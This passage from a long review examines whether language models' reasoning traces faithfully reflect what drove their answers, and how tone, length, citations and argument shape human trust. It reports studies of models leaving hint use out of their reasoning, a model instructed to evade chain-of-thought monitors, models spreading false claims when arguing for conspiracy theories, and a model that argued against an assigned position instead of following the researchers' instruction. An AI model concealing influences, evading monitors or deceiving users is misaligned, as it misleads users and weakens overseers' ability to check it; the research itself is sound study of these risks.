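| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.0% | 15.0% | 99.8% |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 18.4% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.3% | 39.8% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 48.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% | 48.0% | 99.8% |
| All 11 models | 20.7% | 21.8% | 99.4% |

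The table can't establish Mehta's conclusion that models see influential information and choose not to report it. His percentages count every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint, answered correctly and so had no need to mention it. They are therefore not comparable with Chen's or Young's, which count only answers that the hint changed. The follow-up question is also leading, and the model still had the original question in front of it. A "yes" shows that the model could find the hint when asked to look, but not that it had knowingly used the hint to answer.

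Telling a model to report any hints isn't a good remedy, because it can make the model's answers less accurate. When Mehta did this, every response mentioned the hint, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points and the rate at which models followed wrong hints rose by 23.7 points. On questions without hints, he counted false reports in 68.2% of responses. That figure may be too high, because he searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also appear in a truthful "I notice no hints". The loss of accuracy doesn't depend on the word search.

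### What it means when the reasoning mentions no hint

Young also searched for acknowledgments of the hint separately in the reasoning traces and in the answers that followed. About 87.5% of the traces acknowledged it, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. The gap may also arise simply because answers are much shorter than traces and leave out most of their content.

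The difference is large for a reader, whatever its cause. Suppose that something in the prompt that the user hasn't noticed decides 20 of every 100 answers, and that Young's percentages apply to those 20. The traces acknowledge the influence in 17.5 of them. Of the 82.5 traces that don't mention it, 2.5, or 3%, belong to answers that it decided. A user who finds no mention in a trace can therefore be fairly confident that no such influence decided the answer.

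If a dubious influence decides 20 of 100 answers and the answer texts acknowledge it in only 5.7 of those cases, it also decides 14.3 of the other 94.3 answers, or 15%. A user who sees no acknowledgment learns very little, because she should have put the chance at 20% before reading anything. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disclosure rate of 25%, the figure would be 16% even for someone who read the whole reasoning trace. A mention of a dubious influence is worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is weak evidence that there was no such influence, unless the model usually discloses them.

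A user who suspects that her own opinion swayed the chatbot can test this better by asking again than by reading its reasoning. She can open a new conversation and ask the same mortgage question, this time saying she leans towards a variable rate. As in the hint experiments, if the recommendation repeatedly changes with her stated preference, that suggests her preference is influencing it.

### Whether the written steps do any work

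The hint experiment tests whether the stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Another kind of experiment tests whether the stated steps influence the answer at all. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes how Lanham and others (2023) did this. They deleted parts of a model's reasoning or inserted mistakes, had the model continue from the altered text, and checked whether its answers changed.

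On difficult questions, accuracy dropped a lot, and it dropped most when the inserted mistake came early. On easy questions it hardly changed, even when the researchers deleted all the reasoning. The model evidently did not need the steps to answer the easy questions, so a reader who assumed they showed how it reached the answer would have been mistaken. On the difficult questions, where readers most need help, the answer did depend on the written reasoning. This doesn't contradict Chen's finding that hints go unmentioned more often on hard questions, because an answer can depend on both the written steps and an influence the model doesn't mention.

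*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, on film reviews and school mathematics. For most general-purpose models, the removed sentence was needed less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, which their developers trained to reason by reinforcement learning, depended on their steps much more. Some other models that write out their reasoning did not, and on the film reviews Grok 4 depended on its steps less in its reasoning mode than without it. "Decorative" may be too harsh in some cases, since a good argument that makes its main point twice would also hold up without one of its sentences.

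Even when a model depends on its trace, the words may work differently for the model than for a human reader. Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the experiment with the integral, has argued this with several colleagues. Palod and colleagues summarise the group's earlier work as showing that traces can lead to right answers without meaning anything to a reader, and that a correct trace is only loosely connected with a correct answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati studied *distillation*, in which developers train one model on text written by another. R1's traces were good training material, but people found them the least interpretable of the texts they compared.

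If the usefulness of reasoning to a model and its clarity to a person can differ this much, readers have reason to be careful with phrases such as "But wait". These look like the hesitations of somebody solving a problem and may work that way, or they may be habits of style that training rewarded for other reasons. Lanham's results count against the most sceptical reading, that the content never matters, because if that were true, a mistake planted in the reasoning would do no harm.

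### What readers take for a faithful account

Readers don't seem able to make up for this by spotting unfaithful reasoning. According to Palod and colleagues, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma and others, 2024) found that people who saw one response at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. Chatbot users also normally see one response at a time. These trust ratings don't show whether people would have been equally likely to act on both kinds of response.

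People may instead favor clarity, which would explain why Palod's participants preferred V3's justifications to R1's own traces as accounts of how R1 had reached its answers. The participants couldn't observe that process, and people who want to understand find a tidy text more satisfying than a messy one.

### What the main products display

Most users of commercial systems never see the text these experiments examined. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries, while DeepSeek R1 shows its reasoning trace. The companies' developer documentation, as of November 2026, is more specific.

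Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model. On the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is hidden unless the developer requests it, so an application's developer decides whether its users see any reasoning. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models replaced it with a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

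OpenAI likewise tells developers that they can't see its models' reasoning through the programming interface. The exceptions are its gpt-oss models, which people can run on their own computers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return these models' reasoning traces, and says the models OpenAI runs itself won't offer this "for the time being".

Anthropic's stated reason for summarising is "preventing misuse", and it hides the summaries by default mainly so that answers start to appear sooner. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify the misuse, but one likely candidate is distillation, given how well traces can train other models. Anthropic also warns that its newest models may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning, and labels such refusals "reasoning extraction". When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, its reasons for hiding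 the trace included competitive advantage, the user's experience and its wish to monitor what the model wrote.

Hiding the reasoning in order to monitor it could make it more faithful. A company that shows traces to customers has to make them presentable, and training them to be presentable might remove the remarks a monitor looks for. But when the traces are hidden, customers see only a summary. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary could omit a passing remark about an answer key as easily as the summary of R1's integral omitted the calculus.

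### Informative without being complete

Defenders of stated reasoning can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that traces have some value. A witness's testimony can help settle a case even if she doesn't mention everything that influenced her. Young attributes a version of this argument to Baker and others, who distinguish the strict requirement that a trace mirror the model's internal computation from the weaker one that it correlate with behaviour one cares about. A trace can meet the weaker requirement without meeting the strict one.

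There is good evidence that reasoning traces often do reveal how the answer was reached. Across 13 evaluations, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. Lanham's edits also support this for difficult questions. However, OpenAI's monitors had access to the reasoning itself, which its customers don't. They were also looking for misbehaviour, and a model that makes an honest mistake in an integral has no bad intentions to reveal.

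The correlation may also weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it provides little evidence about how often Astra leaves out an ordinary influence such as a user's opinion. But OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model besides reading its reasoning, and users see less of that reasoning than OpenAI does.

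The usefulness of an incomplete trace may also depend on which influences it omits. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A user checking a single answer would have seen most of the hints that could spoil it, but one using the traces to assess R1's skill at logic puzzles would have credited it with solutions that depended on hints.

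## How much of the effect comes from tone, confidence and manner?

Most users can see how an AI presents its answer but not how the AI reached it. Presentation includes the answer's length, how certain it sounds, whether it cites sources and how friendly it is. If people accept more answers when only the presentation changes, some of the effect that researchers attribute to reasoning must come from how the reasoning is presented. Experimenters have varied these features one at a time, but few kept the content exactly the same.

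A cue can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between them. If a chatbot is equally friendly in both cases, its friendliness can do little except make users more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Hedging can help users judge answers, provided the AI hedges more often when it is wrong.

### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which were right between 50% and 63% of the time. The questions, from exams and trivia quizzes, were too hard for most participants, who had to judge mainly by the models' text.

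For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with a long one.

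Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The last column shows d', which equals √2 × z(AUC) if the ratings for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Source of the confidence rating | AUC | d' |
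|---|---|---|
| The models' own probabilities | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.94 to 1.10 |
| People, ordinary explanation | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| People, statement of certainty only | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| People, long explanation with a statement of certainty | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The difference between the last two rows is probably due to chance, since the data are about four times as likely if long explanations don't affect how well people tell right answers from wrong ones as if they do. Length therefore raised people's confidence without helping them judge the answers. If people take a long explanation as a sign that the answer is right, it may even be a sign that the answer is wrong, because harder questions often need longer explanations.

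Comparing the last two rows also tests the effect of adding reasons, since only one row had any. But it isn't a fair test of ordinary reasons, because the researchers had told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure regardless of their actual confidence. In one question, a cart hits another and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 correctly answers that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for two carts stuck together. Reasons that a model makes up to fit an assigned tone are less likely to show whether the answer is right.

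### Expressed certainty

In the same experiment, people were much less confident in an answer when the model said it was "not sure" than when it said "somewhat sure", and "sure" raised their confidence further. The evidence for both differences was very strong for each of the three models separately. The effect of explanation length was less clear even with all the data combined, which suggests that wording had more influence than length.

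In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about obscure capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an imaginary AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after confident openings and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time after doubtful ones. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is..." nearly as often as on confident ones, so a model that simply states its answers sounds certain to most people.

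Participants had no answers to judge, so they couldn't have shown any discrimination, and this result reflects only their threshold. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on whole answers in a larger experiment with 404 people. According to a summary of the paper, people who saw expressions of uncertainty accepted fewer wrong answers to medical questions and were more accurate. The effect was stronger when the hedge was in the first person than when it was impersonal, such as "there is uncertainty".

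The gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because rejecting more answers of every kind also raises accuracy when an AI is wrong often enough. "I'm not sure" and an impersonal hedge express the same doubt, so the difference in their effects is harder to explain if people respond only to the information. Perhaps they read the first as a speaker's judgment of this answer and the second as a routine disclaimer.

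### Confidence as a number or a colour

An AI can display its confidence as a number instead of hedging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers and reasoning. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded red.

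The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Since half of the answers were wrong, more agreement without more accuracy suggests that the shading made people more willing to accept answers in general without helping them tell which were right.

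There are two possible reasons why shading doubtful words in red made people agree more. The shading measures how likely the model was to choose each word, and a word may be unlikely only because there were several ways to say the same thing. Readers may also have taken all the unshaded text as safe. The comparison between displays is imperfect, because a bar, a diagram and coloured text differ in more than their level of detail. The scores also weren't necessarily accurate, because Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test current methods as they are and deliberately didn't select answers with accurate scores.

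### When tone tracks accuracy

Relying on a speaker's tone makes sense if the speaker sounds confident only when right. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having people play 50 rounds with Marvin. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look up the answer themselves. After each round, they learned whether they had chosen well.

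People can tell right answers from wrong ones extremely well by tone alone if the tone is accurate. In one version, Marvin was confident whenever it was right and doubtful whenever it was wrong. In the early rounds, players relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the doubtful ones, a d' of about 3.0, far higher than in any of the experiments with reasoning. Over all the rounds, they chose correctly 97% of the time. The researchers had excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants as possible spammers, which inflates these figures, but not by enough to explain the effect.

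When an AI's stated confidence isn't accurate, the damage can last. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and made no more such errors after that. Players chose correctly 76% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 86% in the remaining 30. When Marvin instead expressed doubt about five right answers, players did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. Zhou and colleagues call the harm from overconfidence long-term, but they tracked it for only 30 more questions, with 25 people in each version.

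Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if real models matched their wording to their internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the assigned wording happened to match, for example when a low-confidence answer came with "I am not sure". For all three models, people's confidence in these cases was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing responses, so it doesn't show how people would adapt to such a system over time.

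On the multiple-choice questions, matching the wording didn't make the answers participants gave after seeing the model's more accurate. People could tell an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Across all the experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. An accurate hedge is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask someone who knows.

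### How well models' stated confidence tracks accuracy

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often nine models from 2023 expressed confidence or doubt. When the researchers just asked a question, only about 5% of the answers expressed either. When they also prompted for reasoning or an indication of certainty, about 20% of answers were confident and 14% doubtful. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%.

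By these figures, a user who accepted every confident answer and rejected every doubtful one would have accepted about 70% of the right answers in those two groups and 50% of the wrong ones, for a d' of about 0.54. This is close to the 0.57 that Palod's participants scored when they read whole reasoning traces, though the questions were different. So the models' tone carried some information, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

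Models leave out their doubts partly because they are trained to please human raters. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a text, on plain, confident and doubtful replies. It gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train such reward models, people also preferred hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may also leave out doubts because, once they have committed to an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

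*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and others in which models favoured decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also cites an older study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Users can't use a confidence figure to choose between answers if it is nearly always about 94%.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on medical questions with missing information, a situation doctors often face. Both commercial and freely downloadable models remained highly confident and answered even when the evidence was insufficient. Ordinary tests of medical knowledge can hide this failure because they always include the right answer among the options.

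A model's internal probabilities are often a better guide than its words to whether its answer is right, so its explanation can leave out useful information about its reliability. In Steyvers's experiments, these probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The experiments deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the figures may not apply to everyday questions.

### Citations

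Citations make an answer look scholarly even if nobody reads the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

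Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust almost as much as five. The researchers say in their abstract that even random citations increased trust, but their results support this only weakly. In their main analysis, a relevant citation added 0.39 points to trust, and a random one added 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. They compared random citations directly with no citations only for answers whose links people had inspected, and found no significant difference (7.55 with random citations, 7.73 with none).

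Even the finding that people trusted random citations less than relevant ones is doubtful. Each citation appeared as a number, such as [1], and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for about one answer in ten, and otherwise could not have known that a link was random. When they did check, answers with random links scored only about 0.6 points below the average for answers with citations. Since these were about a tenth of the answers, they can account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.27-point difference.

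The rest may be a chance difference between the groups. The commands in the supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

People who inspected a citation also trusted the answer less, but that may be because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look. After inspecting a random citation, people didn't trust the next answers any less. The experiment also doesn't show whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers didn't compare ratings of the two. Kim's later experiment did, and it found that links helped people reject wrong answers.

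Higher or lower trust may not change what people do with an answer. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, gave 26 researchers a tool that splits an AI's answer into separate claims, shows which ones the source papers support and points out what the answer left out. The participants trusted the AI significantly less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but they relied on it just as much when they had to edit text it had written. *PaperTrail* attributes this to the effort of the task and the limited time.

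### Friendliness and the speaker's identity

Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were testing a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). It had two versions, one much more conversational than the other, and people found the false claims more credible when they came from the more conversational one.

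Some participants also saw a small warning icon, a button for checking the information or a button they had to press before continuing. The warning alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to press it did. People who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with, as with the citations. But the result fits Kim's experiment, where links mainly helped the people who opened them.

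Liao and Sundar's experiment used only false information, so it can't show whether a friendly manner just made people more willing to accept any answer or also made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The speaker's identity also mattered in the 1981 experiment on compulsory exams and in the experiment where empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. An AI label may therefore make people more careful with some texts, but neither experiment tested whether a label helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

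### Tone compared with reasons

Adding a justification in Kim's later experiment lowered the acceptance threshold, c, by about 0.25. The justifications and traces in Palod's experiment lowered it by slightly less. In Zhou's experiment, where participants saw only the opening words, changing a plain statement to a doubtful one reduced reliance from nearly 90% to about 10%, a shift in c of about 2.6, or ten times as much. This exaggerates the importance of tone, because in ordinary use a reader also has the answer, the reasons and some knowledge of the subject.

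The effect of citations looks smaller. The 0.39-point rise in trust is about a sixth of a standard deviation of the ratings, though trust ratings and decisions to accept an answer aren't directly comparable.

These effects may not simply add up when the cues appear together. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that controlled experiments establish the effect of particular cues, while people in real conversations meet many at once. A typical chatbot answer may be long, friendly and free of hedges, with a list of links at the end. A reader already convinced by the length, friendliness and lack of hedging may gain little further confidence from the links.

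The cues also overlap in experiments on reasoning itself, because an answer with a justification is nearly always longer than one without, and a model asked to explain why an answer is correct will usually sound sure of it. Length and tone may therefore account for some of the lower threshold in Kim's and Palod's experiments. The empty explanations that Eiband and colleagues propose as a baseline could separate these effects, but only if they were as long as the real ones and sounded as certain.

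## Does argument from an AI persuade more when it is true?

An AI can be as friendly and long-winded about a wrong answer as about a right one, but the wrong answer may be harder to argue for. Evidence for a true claim usually exists, while anyone arguing for a false one has to invent evidence or use it misleadingly. If readers notice the difference, as the theory of epistemic vigilance implies they should, an AI's reasoning would persuade them more when its answer is right. Researchers have tested this mostly on politics, conspiracy theories and news, with models instructed to change people's minds.

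### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 20% on average and the change lasted two months, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. The paper questioned an assumption psychologists often made, that facts have little effect on people who believe in conspiracy theories because they in some sense want to believe them.

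The facts may not have been responsible. People could have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, or responded to a patient and respectful conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed the possible causes one at a time in experiments with 2,193 American believers. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. They also halved the length of the AI's replies, replaced the conversation with a single message, or told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. The effect survived all of these changes. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. (The researchers planned the first experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so it could have missed smaller losses.)

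Who people think they're talking to doesn't seem to matter much either. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the AI's messages worked whether participants thought they came from a human or an AI. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, cites research by Boissin and others (2025) in which the effect persisted when people thought they were talking to an expert.

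This is good evidence that the content of an argument persuades people. It doesn't show that the content has to be true, because the AI nearly always argued against something false. An AI defending a false theory can also offer dates, names and figures, and a listener may not know which are real.

### More claims, more persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy the researchers tried, including storytelling and moral appeals.

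The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded people. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But the instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The focus on facts therefore gave people at least 15 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims under other instructions.

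The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to show how lying affects persuasion. Across all conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones, after accounting for the total number of claims.

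Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Under this restriction, its messages fell from 294 words to about 55, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

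Halving the replies made little difference in *Just the Facts*, but the later restriction was more severe. It cut messages to less than a fifth of their length and made people wait for them, so readers had fewer claims to consider and more time to question each one. The experiment can't separate these effects.

Accuracy seems to have mattered little to participants. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. That difference is weak evidence because there were few conditions and the two counts tend to rise together. Participants' ratings are more informative. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely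 associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

People may take a large number of claims as a sign that a position is right, as when readers with no personal stake in an issue agreed more with nine arguments than with three. But opinions formed with so little thought should fade especially quickly, and the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

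Most political positions are neither true nor false, so these experiments can't show whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing that requires an AI to argue for and against claims whose truth researchers can check.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so a model arguing for one was nearly always defending a false claim. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the models to lie.

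The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows what share of the models' factual claims in support of the theories a separate AI system rated as false.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
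| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models could lie, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. Gemini was better at lowering belief, Claude was better at raising it, and the other models did both about equally well. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. In the paper's pooled analysis, however, the AI that argued against the theories got higher ratings, which conflicts with the paper's abstract. We would expect equal effects in both directions if an AI's reasons merely persuade people.

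Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for the theories by nearly two thirds, from an average rise in belief of 11.9 points to 4.6. In 14.8% of these conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest. About four points of the drop in the average therefore came from weaker arguments, and a little over three from the model's failure to comply. By these figures, non-compliance accounts for less than half of the drop, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to it.

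Truth seems to have had an advantage when GPT-4o had to be accurate on both sides. Among comparable conversations in which it followed its instructions, arguing for the theory moved belief about three points less than arguing against it. The 95% interval for this difference runs from almost zero to six points. GPT-4o could still raise belief by misleading people with true statements, such as by mentioning a real government programme and leaving out the facts that make it irrelevant.

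Other results are more favourable to truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Hearing the case against the theories also made people much more willing to post against them online, while hearing the case for them had little effect on what people would post. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting point. But the correction had advantages besides being true, since it came last and the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them.

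The largest advantage for truth came from GPT-5.2's behaviour. When researchers told it to argue for the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average.

### Explanations for false headlines

An AI can also support a false claim with a short explanation rather than a long conversation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate how true 20 headlines or trivia statements were, from 1 to 5. After rating each statement, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Some also saw an explanation. The AI was sometimes honest and sometimes called a true statement false or a false one true.

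False verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports twice as many participants and the same conclusion.)

This result may exaggerate how persuasive false explanations are. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. Honest explanations often support what people already think, so there is less room for them to change a rating. Comparing false verdicts with and without an explanation is more useful here, because both push ratings in the same direction.

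Participants did find explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning the reasons didn't support the verdict. But a valid argument can start from a false premise. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change because two processes used in it, lyophilization and chromatography, give off carbon monoxide. Both processes are real, and a reader can see how the claim about them would support the conclusion. But the reader needs another source to find out that they don't contribute much to climate change.

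### Showing the arguments for both sides

A reader who can't test a false premise might still doubt it after seeing the case for the other side. Si and colleagues (2023) tested this on fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They used a *contrastive explanation*, which, much like Palod's two-sided one, gave arguments both for and against a claim. When the ordinary, one-sided explanation was wrong, people judged the claim more accurately with the contrastive one. But when the one-sided explanation was right, their accuracy was 87% with it and only 73% with the contrastive one, because the model could also produce a convincing argument for the wrong side.

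This makes contrastive explanations a poor choice for a very accurate AI, if only the number of correct judgments matters. Suppose the AI is right about 90 claims in 100 and people respond as they did in the experiment. With contrastive explanations, they would make about 12.6 fewer correct judgments on those 90 claims (14% of 90). They could gain at most ten on the remaining claims, which would not make up the loss. The accuracy at which gains and losses balance is at most about 88%, and probably well below that. Contrastive explanations also didn't make people significantly more accurate than passages retrieved by a search did, which suggests that a second argument can't replace evidence.

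### Debates in front of a judge

Irving and others proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Two models argue for different answers over several rounds, and a judge decides which is right. Unlike the two sides of a contrastive explanation, the models can answer each other. The method relies on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

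Early experiments reached different conclusions about whether debate helps judges, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and others (2022) found that short debates did not help judges without full access to the information answer questions about long reading passages. Khan and others (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

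The debaters in Khan's experiments had read a text that the judge could not see. If an opponent misrepresented the text, an honest debater could tell the judge what it said, so the judge gained information as well as arguments. A longer debate also gives an honest debater more chances to reply. When debaters have no such private source, a judge may do just as well without them. In that setting, Kenton and others (2024) found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

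Two recent experiments with human judges are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports that debate made people's judgments of COVID-19 claims 6.9% more accurate, while a single advocate made them 1.3% less accurate.

Carro and colleagues tested judges on little-known facts about science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. They chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with the debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single advocate.

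The result is less certain than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, the group had 92 people, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68% and includes 50%. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it with other judges. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% after reading the debate and before any discussion. That is clearly better than guessing, but people still chose the wrong answer about four times in ten.

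The debaters in this experiment had no private text, but Opus 4.5 probably knew much more about the topics than the judges did, which may have had a similar effect. Carro and colleagues cite research by Elasky and others (2026) in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling which answer was right.

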